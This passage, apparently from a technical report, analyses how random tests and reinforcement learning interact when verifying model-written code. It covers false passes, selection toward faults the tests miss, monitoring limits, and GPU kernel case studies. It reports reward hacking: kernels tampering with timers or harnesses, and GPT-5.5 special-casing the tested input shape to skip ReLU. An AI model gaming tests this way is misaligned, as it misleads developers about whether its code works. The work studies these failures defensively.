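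Bertran and colleagues found both outcomes in agents working on machine-learning benchmarks, not program tests. When the agents saw only validation scores, fresh agents without access to the validation set could largely reproduce the results from a 32-token summary of the method. When the agents had the validation data and a prompt to maximise the score at all costs, they performed over 10% better on it than on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. These results suggest that reusing test data is most dangerous when the system being scored can see or reconstruct it, which a policy normally can't do with hidden tests.

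### How likely a passing program is to be correct

How strongly a pass points to correctness depends, as noted earlier, on the mix of programs the policy writes. If a share c of the policy's programs is correct and each faulty one passes with probability m, the share of wrong programs among those that pass is

(1−c)m / (c + (1−c)m)

Suppose half of the programs are correct and each has to pass 50 fresh tests.

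| Failure rate of the faulty half (θ_D) | Chance that a faulty program passes | Wrong programs among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 61% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 49% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |

The classical bound holds in every row. After 50 passed tests, it puts the failure rate below 5.8% at 95% confidence, and every faulty program in the last three rows does have a failure rate below that. If training moves a policy from the first row to the third, passing all 50 tests goes from strong evidence of correctness to almost none, although the bound and the size of the test suite haven't changed.

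Nor does it help to sample more programs until one passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that if a system picks one of the accepted programs at random, the chance of ending up with a correct program is

(a/s) × (1 − (1−s)^N)

Here N is the number of samples, s is the probability that a sample passes, and a is the probability that it is correct and passes. Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one passes, but the share of correct programs among those that pass stays at a/s. This share is 51% in the third row of the table.

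Across a collection of tasks, the share of wrong answers can even grow with the number of attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems with limited human-written tests. They attribute it to the model solving the easy tasks within a few attempts, which leaves the hard ones, where wrong programs are more likely to pass.

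A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. On an easy task, 90% of a policy's programs are correct and no wrong programs pass the tests. On a hard task, 1% are correct and 5% are wrong but pass. If the policy makes one attempt at each task, about 5% of the programs that pass are wrong. If it keeps trying until both tasks have a passing program, the one for the easy task is correct, but the one for the hard task is wrong five times out of six, so about 42% of the accepted programs are wrong. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they compared.

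The kind of mistake a model makes also changes with its ability. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, treating a program as correct if it also passed the much larger test suite of HumanEval+. Only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs make up a larger share of the passing programs from weaker models. Both findings can be true because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs, so those that pass can still be a smaller share of all passing programs.

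Training could make a pass either stronger or weaker evidence that a program is correct. If a policy improved from 50% to 90% correct while the pass rate of its wrong programs rose from 1.5% to 31%, the share of wrong programs among those that pass would rise from 1.5% to 3.3%. A pass would then be slightly weaker evidence, even though the policy was much better. This combination of figures is hypothetical, and Iyengar's comparison covers different models tested on fixed human-written suites, not one policy before and after training. The comparison does show that the same tests can have more difficulty finding a stronger model's faults, so a miss probability measured early in training may be too low later on.

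Test results sometimes don't contain enough information to identify a correct program. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) reports an experiment with 500 candidate programs per task and model-written tests. On BigCodeBench, the best possible use of the test results would select a correct program for 61.7% of tasks, 18.6 percentage points below the share of tasks that had a correct candidate. Correct and incorrect programs often behaved identically on the tests, so no selection rule based on those tests could reliably distinguish them.

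A Bayesian assessor doesn't need an exact prior, such as the uniform one Littlewood and Wright used, but the assessor's assumptions still affect how many tests are needed. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the assessor specifies only how much prior probability lies in each of three ranges and assumes the worst case within them. Different predictions then require different numbers of failure-free runs, whereas under the uniform prior the same 4,602 runs support several predictions.

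Selection also changes which faults are left. Suppose 50% of a policy's programs are correct, 40% fail on one generated input in ten, and 10% fail only on inputs the generator never produces. Before testing, one in five faulty programs has a fault that the tests can't find. Among the faulty programs that pass 50 tests, 98% do. This shift comes from filtering alone, before the policy has learned anything from the reward. The remaining faults are mostly on inputs the generator never produces, where passing the tests gives the least information about how a program will behave in use.

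### From the test distribution to the use distribution

There is a guarantee about use that holds wherever the faults are and however training selected the program. It depends on the density ratio, B, which is the largest factor by which any input is more likely in use than in testing. By definition U(x) ≤ B·D(x) for every input x. Adding this up over the inputs in the failure set F gives

θ_U = Σ U(x) ≤ B × Σ D(x) = B·θ_D

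The derivation makes no assumption about F, so it also covers a program written to fail on inputs the generator rarely samples. A known, finite B replaces the assumption about fault location that premise 2 needed.

When D and U are the same, B is 1, and this is the classical case of testing from the operational profile. If some inputs occur in use but never in testing, B is infinite and the bound is empty. A weaker statement then remains true:

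θ_U ≤ B′·θ_D + u

Here B′ is the largest ratio among inputs that the generator can produce, and u is the share of use that it can't produce.

In the sorting example, 1,000 passes correctly put θ_D below 0.3%, but the faulty program fails on 5% of its runs in use. If users and the generator produce short lists in the same relative proportions, B′ is 0.95 and the weaker statement gives an upper bound of about 5.3% on θ_U. Nearly all of that bound comes from lists the generator never produces, so running more tests from the same generator won't reduce that part.

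Suppose the developer changes the generator so that one list in 1,000 is long, and the proportions among long lists also match those in use. Long lists are then 50 times as common in use as in testing, so B is 50. To certify that the failure rate in use is below 5%, the developer must show that θ_D is below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 tests at 95% confidence. The faulty program would still have a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests. If the developer drew tests directly from the use distribution, 59 would be enough.

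Matching the lengths isn't enough, because B is the largest ratio for any input. About one in 3.6 million random lists of ten different numbers is already in ascending order. If a tenth of users' ten-element lists are already sorted, the ratio for those lists is about 363,000, even if the generator produces the right share of ten-element lists. This matters because some sorting algorithms are much slower on sorted input. Chen, Lii and colleagues give a more extreme example, a branch that runs only when two 64-bit integers are both zero, which has a probability of 2^−128 under uniform random inputs. If 1% of users entered two zeros, B would be finite but at least 3 × 10^36, and no tester could run enough tests to make use of it.

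Coverage can stop rising while part of a program remains untested. In *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) calculate how many random tests are needed before further tests are unlikely to reach new code, and they checked the result on 7,198 units of Java code. Their calculation covers only code that the test distribution has a non-negligible chance of executing. If the generator produces only short lists, the calculation excludes a sorting function's separate routine for long lists, so coverage could level off without that routine ever running.

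When a language model writes the tests, a mistaken belief about the task can also make B larger. *Verification Trap* (2026) reports that models of different sizes included unsorted lists in a smaller share of their tests when programming prompts falsely stated that the input list was already sorted. This happened on both data sets studied. Even without training against the tests, a policy that reads the same misleading description may write code that works only on sorted lists, and the tests will tend to leave out the inputs that would expose the fault.

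### Mixing in inputs from actual use

A developer can limit B by drawing some of the test inputs from U. If 10% come from U and 90% from the old generator, the new test distribution is 0.9D + 0.1U. This distribution gives every input at least a tenth of the probability it has in use, so B can't exceed 10. In general, drawing a share α of the test inputs from U caps B at 1/α.

For the faulty sorting program, the failure rate under this mixed distribution is 10% of 5%, or 0.5%. About 600 tests are enough to certify a failure rate in use below 5%, at 95% confidence. On average, 60 of these come from U, about as many as the tester would need from U alone. The other 540 add nothing to this guarantee, but they preserve most of the generator's ability to find the faults it was good at finding, because the failure rate under the mixed distribution is at least 90% of the old θ_D.

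The guarantee also combines with the union bound. To cover M programs at once with fresh tests, the developer needs

n ≥ B × (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / θ_U

tests for each program. With B at 10, about 2,760 tests per program give 99% confidence that none of 10,000 programs passes while failing on more than 5% of its runs in use. This is true whatever the training did. The difficulty is practical, since it requires samples of real use, or at least inputs whose probabilities are close enough to put a limit on B.

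Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derive a similar bound for nuclear protection systems. They divide the possible inputs into classes and suppose that testing within each class is representative of use. If class i receives n_i tests without a failure and accounts for a share p_i of use, the failure rate in use is at most

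max(p_i / n_i) × ln(1/δ)

with confidence 1−δ. Taking the maximum removes the assumption in Bishop's older formula that every line is equally likely to be faulty, but the bound gets weaker. In his example with two unevenly tested branches, the factor rises from 17.2 to 50.

Bishop and Povyakalo's example has 3,000 tests in five classes, with six tests in the rarest class. If each class's share of the tests matches its share of use, the 95% bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the rarest class instead makes up 10.2% of use, its share of use is 51 times its share of the tests, and the bound rises to 5.1% (4.0% by an exact calculation). Adding 300 tests to that class lowers the bound to 0.22%, and adding 300 to every class returns it to 0.1%. A small number of extra tests therefore restores most of the protection, provided the tester knows which class needs them.

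### When the fault could be anywhere

Suppose there are N equally important classes of input, and a program fails on every input in one class and nowhere else. A tester may choose n tests by any method, including at random, but has to fix the method before knowing which class has the fault. For any such method, there is at least one class in which the tests would find the fault with probability at most n/N.

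For the proof, let c_i be the probability that the plan tests class i at least once. Since n tests can reach at most n classes, these probabilities add up to at most n. There are N classes, so the average probability is at most n/N, and at least one class has a probability no larger than that. If the fault is in that class, the plan finds it with probability at most n/N. With 1,000 classes and 100 tests, this limit is 10%.

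A tester who picks 100 different classes at random reaches this 10% limit exactly, wherever the fault is. Independent draws do slightly worse, at 9.5%, because they sometimes repeat a class. A fixed list of 100 classes also finds a randomly placed fault 10% of the time, but it never finds one in the other 900 classes. A developer who draws a suite at random and then reuses it throughout training loses the advantage of random choice, because the same 900 classes stay untested.

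A generator that favours some classes has less than an n/N chance of testing any given class it neglects. If it draws a long list once in every 1,000 tests on average, 100 tests will include one at most 10% of the time, however many other classes there are.

The n/N limit is compatible with the guarantees about use. If the 1,000 classes are equally common in use, a fault in one class affects 0.1% of runs. A fault that affects 5% of runs must cover 50 classes, and 59 independent random tests drawn uniformly from the classes will find it with 95% probability. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to showing that a program is correct or that it handles a rare but dangerous input, but a much smaller one to showing that it seldom fails.

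Those 59 tests are enough only if the developer knows how common each class is in use. If the developer knows nothing about this, any single class might make up nearly all of use, and Bishop and Povyakalo's formula requires about 60 tests in each class to certify a 5% failure rate at 95% confidence. For 1,000 classes, that is 60,000 tests per program. If the developer knows that no class exceeds 10% of use, six tests per class are enough, or 6,000 in total.

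## How training can favour programs that fail on rarely sampled inputs

Premise 3 is that training raises the share of programs that fail only on inputs the generator rarely samples. This follows partly from how the reward is calculated, because training removes other faulty programs much faster. A stronger version of the claim is that training pushes the policy towards such programs even when it could write correct ones, which requires the faulty program to have some advantage over the correct one.

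### The reward gap

With a reliable oracle, a correct program earns the all-or-nothing reward of 1 every time. A program with failure rate θ_D earns (1−θ_D)^n on average, so its fault costs it

1 − (1−θ_D)^n ≈ nθ_D

The approximation is good when nθ_D is small. With 20 tests, a fault on 10% of the generator's inputs reduces the expected reward by 88%, while a fault on one input in 10,000 reduces it by 0.2%. A fault that occurs only on inputs the generator never produces doesn't reduce the reward.

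Suppose the policy writes eight programs for a task and all of them have the one-in-10,000 fault. The eight programs get 160 fresh tests in total, and the chance that at least one test exposes the fault is 1−0.9999^160, or about 1.6%. In the other 98.4% of such groups, all eight programs pass, so the policy learns nothing from them.

The model learns little even from a group in which one program fails. The failing program gets an advantage of −2.65, and the seven that pass get +0.38 each, although they have the same fault. The eight advantages add up to zero, so if the programs are nearly identical, the update encourages the fault about as much as it discourages it.

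The policy can learn to avoid the fault only from groups that also contain correct programs. If a group has four correct and four faulty programs, a test exposes the fault about 0.8% of the time, and otherwise the group contains no information about the fault. When one faulty program fails, the correct programs receive a total advantage of 1.51 and the faulty ones a total of −1.51.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) describes a training signal that disappeared in this way. The researchers trained a language model to explain the decisions of access-control rules, which either allow or block a request. One reward program checked only the decision, not the explanation. The model already got nearly every decision right, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave no signal.

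### Common faults disappear first

One round of testing changes the mix of faults among the programs that pass, and training compounds this effect by repeating the selection. In a simplified model, each update multiplies every program's probability by its chance of passing, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After k rounds of n tests, a faulty program's probability relative to a correct program's has been multiplied by (1−θ_D)^(nk), the same factor as after a single round of nk tests.

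Suppose a policy starts with 40% correct programs and 15% in each of four faulty groups, and each round uses 20 fresh tests.

| Rounds | Correct | Fails on 10% of generated inputs | Fails on 1% | Fails on 0.01% | Never fails on generated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 1 | 48% | 2% | 15% | 18% | 18% |
| 10 | 56% | 0% | 3% | 21% | 21% |
| 100 | 59% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 22% |
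| 1,000 | 70% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 26% |

The policy improves throughout, and the average failure rate of its faulty programs falls from 2.8% to 0.0045% after 100 rounds. Training removes the common faults first, so the faults that remain are rare under D, even though no program in the example was written to evade the tests. The programs in the last column rise from 15% to 26% because they gain part of the probability that the other faulty programs lose. Their ratio to the correct programs stays at 15 to 40 in every row.

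Actual training is slower than this. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO with an equation from evolutionary biology in which a type of answer spreads if its reward is above average. As wrong answers become rare, each group of sampled answers contains fewer contrasts between right and wrong to learn from. With a perfect verifier and large groups, the probability of a wrong answer eventually falls as the inverse square of the number of steps, so making wrong answers 100 times rarer takes ten times as many steps.

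### Equal rewards

The last column of the table is a case of indifference: the reward is the same for the faulty program as for the correct one. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known result to show what this implies for training that includes a penalty for drifting from the base model. The best policy under such a reward is

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here π_base(y) is the probability that the base model writes program y, r(y) is the program's reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. If two programs have the same reward, they have the same exponential factor, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the base model.

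Suppose a base model writes a correct sort 4% of the time, the sort that fails only on long lists 1% of the time, and programs that fail the tests the rest of the time. With a very weak penalty, the best policy writes the correct sort 80% of the time and the faulty one 20% of the time. The faulty sort has become 20 times as common, although it never received a higher reward than the correct one.

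With fresh tests, r(y) is the average reward. The fault on one in 10,000 inputs lowers that average by 0.002. If β is 0.01, this multiplies the odds of the faulty program against the correct one by e^−0.2, an 18% reduction. A fault on 10% of inputs lowers the average by 0.88, which multiplies the odds by e^−88 and effectively eliminates the program.

The formula describes the optimum, and training by small steps can end up elsewhere. When the policy adjusts the probability of each program separately, the ratio between two equally rewarded programs changes at a rate proportional to

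(P_1 − P_2) × (1 − V)

where P_1 and P_2 are their probabilities and V is the overall pass rate. The program that is already more common pulls ahead. Training samples it more often, so it collects more of the positive updates.

In the model by Rad and colleagues, this continues until one way of solving the task has displaced all the others. Their analysis concerns correct answers, but it also applies to faulty programs that always pass, because the update depends only on rewards. A faulty approach can displace the others even when most passing programs are correct. Suppose 60% of the passing programs are correct and divide evenly among six approaches, and the other 40% share one faulty approach. An approach's share grows if it is larger than the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.22 here. The faulty approach's share of 0.40 therefore grows, while each correct approach's share of 0.10 shrinks.

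Chance also matters because a group of 8 or 16 programs is a small sample. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which a gene can spread through a small population without being useful. The faulty program's share can therefore change even when rewards are equal, but the direction of the change depends on the base model's tendencies and on chance.

### When a fault pays

A fault becomes an incentive if it comes with a gain larger than the reward gap. For rare faults, a tiny gain is enough.

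A speed bonus is the simplest case. Suppose a faulty program is faster than the correct one and earns an extra b whenever it passes all n tests. Its average reward is (1+b)(1−θ_D)^n, which exceeds the correct program's reward of 1 if b is larger than about nθ_D. With 20 tests and the one-in-10,000 fault, the faulty program breaks even at a bonus of about 0.2% of the reward. Leaving out a check on unusual inputs could easily save enough time to earn more than that.

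Simpler code can earn more reward even without any bonus, because the policy is less likely to make unrelated mistakes when writing it. Suppose the policy makes a fatal mistake in 10% of its attempts at a general solution, but in only 1% of its attempts at a simpler one that has the one-in-10,000 fault. The general approach earns 0.90 on average and the simpler one 0.988. The reward gained from fewer fatal mistakes is more than 40 times the reward lost to the fault.

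On a hard task, a faulty program that passes the tests may be compared mainly with programs that fail. If 0.1% of a policy's attempts are correct and 10% are wrong but pass, about 81% of groups of 16 contain a false pass and only 1.6% contain a correct program. Nearly every update then pushes the policy towards the false passes. If the policy never writes a correct program, the reward can't make one more likely, a limit that Rad and colleagues also derive from their equation. Relatedly, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that policies able to tamper with their own evaluator learned to do so most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

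In experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, under a reward that ignored explanations, the quality of the explanations, as measured by an exact checker, went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error. Another reward checked whether the reasons the model cited were enough to settle the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones, so the model could safely raise its score by citing more. The model began to pad its explanations, and their quality fell to 0.667 while the reward reached 0.940. Training on the exact checker raised quality to 0.871.

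### A blind spot that many tasks share

So far we have considered each task separately, but one set of model weights produces the programs for all of them. Li and colleagues studied the consequences using a very small model and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, their checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer while keeping the checker's overall error rate fixed.

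Before training, an average of 12.8% of each problem's accepted answers were wrong. Training with GRPO in groups of eight lowered this share by about 10 percentage points when every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, but raised it by about 66 points when all problems had the same one. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

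This happens because an update for one problem also changes the model's answers to others. Training on a problem whose checker accepts the wrong answer makes that answer more likely on every problem, and training on one whose checker rejects it makes it less likely. In a simplified version of their analysis, the wrong answer becomes more likely overall if the fraction of problems that accept it is higher than the model's average pass rate. A model could therefore learn an error early in training and lose it later, once its pass rate has risen above that fraction.

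Something similar could happen with test generators. If a pipeline caps input sizes in much the same way for thousands of tasks, careless handling of large inputs passes on nearly all of them and is rarely penalized. This extrapolates a long way from the experiment, in which the shared error was always the same two-digit number, whereas careless handling of large inputs differs from program to program. Even in the small model, the results depended on the size of the training steps.

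### Random and systematic errors

Several studies conclude that reinforcement learning tolerates a good deal of error in the reward, but whether that applies here depends on the kind of error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and not on the task or anything else about the answer. Flipping a randomly chosen tenth of all rewards produces random errors. An error is systematic if it depends on what the model wrote, and the model can learn to trigger or avoid such errors.

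For random errors, a single number predicts the direction of learning. Youden's J is the share of correct programs that pass minus the share of wrong programs that pass:

J = TPR − FPR

TPR and FPR stand for true and false positive rate. A verifier that passes 90% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5, a perfect verifier has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. In the model by Rad and colleagues, the probability p of a wrong program changes at the rate

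dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1−p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong programs die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. Errors that leave J positive slow the process but don't change where it ends, and a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. In their experiments with randomly corrupted rewards on Python tasks, accuracy did rise above J = 0 and fall below it.

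The prediction has exceptions. Gupta and Joshi point out that in those experiments, runs with J = 0.3 ended with scores of 14.6 and 16.0, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. Another study in the survey randomly flipped the rewards of 30% of questions, which gives a J of 0.4, and Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed. Random errors mainly slow learning, but if training is limited, the model may never make up the delay.

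Random tests with a reliable oracle pass every correct program, so their J is 1 minus the average pass rate of the policy's wrong programs and can't be negative. For the starting mix in the table above, J is 0.27. If the errors were random, the policy would eventually write only correct programs, but in the table the share of correct programs can never exceed 73%. The 0.27 is an average over faults that 20 tests nearly always catch and faults that no number of tests will catch, for which J is 0. J also falls as training removes the common faults, to about 0.01 after ten rounds and below 0.001 after 100.

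Drawing fresh inputs for every program makes the verdict on a given program random, but the chance of a false pass, (1−θ_D)^n, still differs from one faulty program to another. With 20 tests, it is 12% for a fault that appears on a tenth of the generator's inputs, 82% for a fault on a hundredth, and 100% for a fault that appears only in lists longer than the generator's limit of 50 elements. The errors would be random in the sense used by Egashira and colleagues only if every wrong program had the same θ_D. Fresh draws never include lists above the limit, so a policy that shifts towards faults in those lists raises its pass rate without becoming more correct.

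A policy won't necessarily exploit a systematic error. Gupta and Joshi call false passes "exploitable" only if the policy can produce them often enough for training to reinforce them. Experimental results are mixed. Systematic false passes stalled or ruined training when Egashira and colleagues planted them in arithmetic tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that training selected among mistakes the model already made, with no sign of learned exploitation.

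### When false passes gain on correct programs

Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) provide such a theory for a simpler training rule. They sort everything a policy can write into correct answers, false passes and rejected answers. Let p be the probability that an answer passes and q the share of false passes among the answers that pass. The average reward is p and does not depend on q.

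The probability of a correct answer is p(1−q), so it can fall while the reward rises. If p goes from 50% to 60% while q goes from 20% to 40%, the probability of a correct answer falls from 40% to 36%. If q reaches only 30%, it rises to 42%.

Whether q grows depends on how the three groups are linked inside the model. Let v_C, v_F and v_R be the directions in which a small change to the model's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct answers, false passes and rejected answers. The log-odds of a false pass among passing answers then change at the rate

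d/dt log(q/(1−q)) = p(1−p) × [(v_F − v_C)·(v_C − v_R) + q‖v_F − v_C‖²]

and q grows exactly when the expression in square brackets is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the changes that make correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones also tend to make false passes more likely relative to correct ones. In a sorting task, for example, a model may go from writing failing programs to writing passing ones mostly by learning to handle short lists. Leakage is positive if learning this favours programs that work only on short lists over general ones, and negative if it favours the general ones.

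The second term, hack bias, is never negative. False passes make up a share q of the passing answers, so they contribute a corresponding part of the training update, and that part grows as they become more common.

In the simplest case, the policy chooses among one correct program, one false pass and one rejected program, each with its own adjustable parameter. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the false pass gains on the correct program only if it is already more common. This matches the earlier result that the more common program has an advantage. In a neural network, the groups share parameters, and the threshold at which the false pass starts to gain can lie anywhere or not exist.

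In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, the outcome depended on the initial share of false passes. When that share was 10%, correctness rose with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. They also trained the language model Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After training with GRPO, 99.4% of the model's answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct. False passes were very easy to produce because the model could just copy the hint, and the team had taught it to write them before reinforcement learning began. The experiment therefore shows how far the process can go when conditions favour false passes, but doesn't measure how often such conditions occur.

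The theory makes three main assumptions, which fit random tests to different degrees. The first is that the verifier never rejects a correct answer (no false negatives). This holds for random tests if the oracle is reliable and no correct program exceeds the time limit.

The second is exact gradient flow, in which training follows the average reward uphill in infinitely small steps, without sampling noise. GRPO takes finite steps based on small groups and rescales the rewards, so the growth condition is only a guide to what it will do.

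The third assumption is a fixed verifier that always gives the same program the same verdict. Stored tests satisfy it. Fresh tests satisfy it for correct programs and for faults on inputs the generator never produces, but a program with a rare fault passes only most of the time. In the three-program case, if the false pass gets through with probability m, the log-odds change at the rate

P_F(m − V) − P_C(1 − V)

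where P_F and P_C are the probabilities of the faulty and the correct program and V is the overall pass rate. Suppose the policy writes the faulty program 30% of the time and the correct one 20% of the time. If the faulty program always passes, the rate is 0.050 in its favour. With the one-in-10,000 fault and 20 fresh tests, m is 0.998 and the rate is 0.049, so fresh testing makes almost no difference at this stage. Once the policy has stopped writing programs that fail outright, the sign changes. With equal shares of correct and faulty programs the rate is −0.001, so the correct program gains, but at about a fiftieth of the earlier speed.

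### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using only the training record is guaranteed to detect false passes, even if the record includes every task, program, verdict, parameter and gradient.

The proof compares two situations in which the verifier behaves identically. For example, two developers each ask for a function that sorts a list, and both use the same generator, with its limit of 50 elements. The first developer will only ever sort short lists, but the second needs to sort lists of any length. Both training runs start from the same model and use the same random choices, so they produce the same program, verdict and update at every step, and their records are identical. The program that fails on long lists is correct for the first developer but a false pass for the second, so any alarm based on these records that warns the second developer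 also gives the first a false alarm.

Even if we know that some of the passing programs are wrong, we can't tell from the record which ones. If a given set of them might be wrong, the record fits equally well with those programs being correct and the others wrong. A monitor that labels a given program will therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. Nor can any automatic correction based on the record guarantee fewer false passes without losing correct programs, because the same correction would do the opposite in the reversed case.

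Penalising drift from the base model doesn't remove this limit. Moya and colleagues show that under exact gradient flow, if the policy starts at the base model with a pass rate of p_0, the penalty keeps the change in the probability of a false pass below √((1−p_0)/(2β)). With p_0 at 50% and β at 1, the bound still allows a change of up to 50 percentage points, and with β at 0.1 it exceeds 100 percentage points. The penalty limits decreases in false passes as well as increases, so it can also hold back improvement.

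These results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible definition of correctness. Someone who knows what sorting means can still read the program and find the mistake in its code for long lists. That knowledge and the audits of passing programs that Moya and colleagues propose as a remedy both come from outside the record.

Fresh tests weaken the result for faults that the generator can trigger. If the policy writes the same program with the one-in-10,000 fault 500 times, the program is run on 10,000 different tests, and the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. A monitor that pools results by program could detect that failure, even though the reward for each attempt almost never reflects the fault. A stored suite returns the same verdict all 500 times. If the fault affects only lists longer than the generator's limit, fresh tests also return the same verdict each time, and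 the impossibility proof applies in full.

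## Programs fitted to a known test generator: GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on a graphics processor and performs one computation, such as multiplying two matrices or applying a function to every element of a tensor (an array of numbers). Developers usually test model-written kernels on random tensors of a fixed shape and compare each kernel's output with a reference program's. They also reward speed. A kernel that skips part of the computation runs faster, and it still passes if that part is never needed to get the correct output on the random tensors.

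GPU kernels are a natural place to look for faults that increase reward. If the test generator never triggers a fault, the faulty kernel gets a higher reward than a correct one even if it is only slightly faster.

### A reward for speed

The standard benchmark, KernelBench, has 250 problems: 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 chains of operations (Level 2) and 50 complete neural networks (Level 3). Each problem contains a reference program written with the PyTorch library and a short function that generates random inputs. According to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), KernelBench draws five random inputs, all of the same shape.

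Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model with GRPO on 180 of these problems. A kernel that matched the reference on randomized inputs earned

0.3 + T_baseline / T_kernel

where T_baseline is PyTorch's running time and T_kernel is the kernel's. A kernel that didn't match earned nothing.

Suppose 15 kernels in a group of 16 are correct and exactly as fast as PyTorch, so each earns 1.3. The 16th skips nearly all the work, runs 100 times as fast and passes the tests, so it earns 100.3. Its advantage is +3.87. Each correct kernel's advantage is −0.26, so the update makes all 15 less likely. Under an all-or-nothing reward, all 16 would earn the same amount and the group would have no effect.

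Programs can also tamper with the timer or the test harness, which is a different failure from having a fault that the test inputs miss. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) rejected 14.5% of agent submissions, many of which had tampered with one or the other.

### The ReLU shortcut

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested in *KernelBench-Verified* whether kernels that pass KernelBench also work on other values. They gave the benchmark's standard prompt to seven models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, three versions of Anthropic's Claude, two of Google's Gemini, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Each model wrote five kernels per problem and was scored on the speed of the fastest correct one.

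The standard inputs are random numbers from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Zhang and colleagues ran the kernels on four versions of these inputs, all with the same shapes: unchanged, multiplied by 3, by 0.01, and by −1. They counted a kernel as incorrect if it failed on any version.

One problem asks for ReLU, a function common in neural networks that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The test input is a tensor of 4,096 by 393,216 elements, or about 1.6 billion. None of them is negative, so ReLU returns the same values.

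GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checks the shape of its input. If the shape is exactly 4,096 by 393,216, the program returns the input without any computation. Otherwise it runs a correct ReLU kernel. The program passed the standard test with a 374-fold speedup, the largest in the study.

Its failure set is

F = {x : x has shape 4,096 × 393,216 and at least one negative element}

An input must meet both conditions to expose the fault, and this determines which tests can find it.

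| Test input | What the program does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tested shape, values from 0 to 1 | Returns the input, which is correct | Pass |
| Tested shape, values multiplied by 3 | Returns the input, which is correct | Pass |
| Tested shape, values multiplied by 0.01 | Returns the input, which is correct | Pass |
| Tested shape, values multiplied by −1 | Returns negative numbers instead of zeros | Fail |
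| Any other shape, any values | Runs the correct kernel | Pass |

The original generator never produces a negative number, so θ_D is exactly 0 and more draws can't help. Tests at other shapes can't help either, even if they include negative numbers, because they run the correct kernel.

A single test with suitable values is enough. If the elements came from a normal distribution centred on zero, about half of the 1.6 billion would be negative. The same is true of most uses of ReLU, since a function that removes negative numbers has no purpose when there are none. For tensors of this shape, θ_U is therefore close to 1 while θ_D is 0, about as large a gap as there can be. (The density-ratio bound is empty here.)

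Zhang and colleagues consider the shortcut deliberate, because the numbers in the shape check match those in the prompt's input function and the program includes a correct kernel for everything else. The program also uses the shape check in place of a slower check that no element is negative. The slower check would make the shortcut safe, but it would require reading the whole tensor, which would remove most of the speedup.

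### How many kernels fail on other values

Zhang and colleagues also corrected the speed comparison. They turned on TF32, a hardware mode that speeds up PyTorch's matrix multiplication, so kernels had to beat a faster baseline. They counted a problem as affected by the hidden tests if at least one model had a kernel that passed on the standard inputs but failed on one of the four versions. They counted it as affected by the faster baseline if at least one model's speedup fell by half or more.

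| Level | Problems | Hidden tests only | Faster baseline only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 26 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 32 | 5 |
| 3 | 50 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 250 | 29 (11.6%) | 53 (21.2%) | 6 (2.4%) |

The 11.6% is a share of problems, not of kernels, and a problem counts if even one of the seven models fails. Including the problems affected by both corrections, the hidden tests changed a verdict on 35 problems. With seven models there are 1,750 combinations of model and problem, so between 2% and 14% of combinations were affected.

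Both corrections together lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup across the benchmark from 1.43 to 0.88, mostly because of the baseline. The hidden tests had their largest effect at Level 1, where they lowered its speedup from 1.37 to 1.17 with the original baseline. These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme values, but a 374-fold result still raises the mean over 100 problems by about 6%. The ReLU program alone could therefore account for more than a third of the Level 1 drop.

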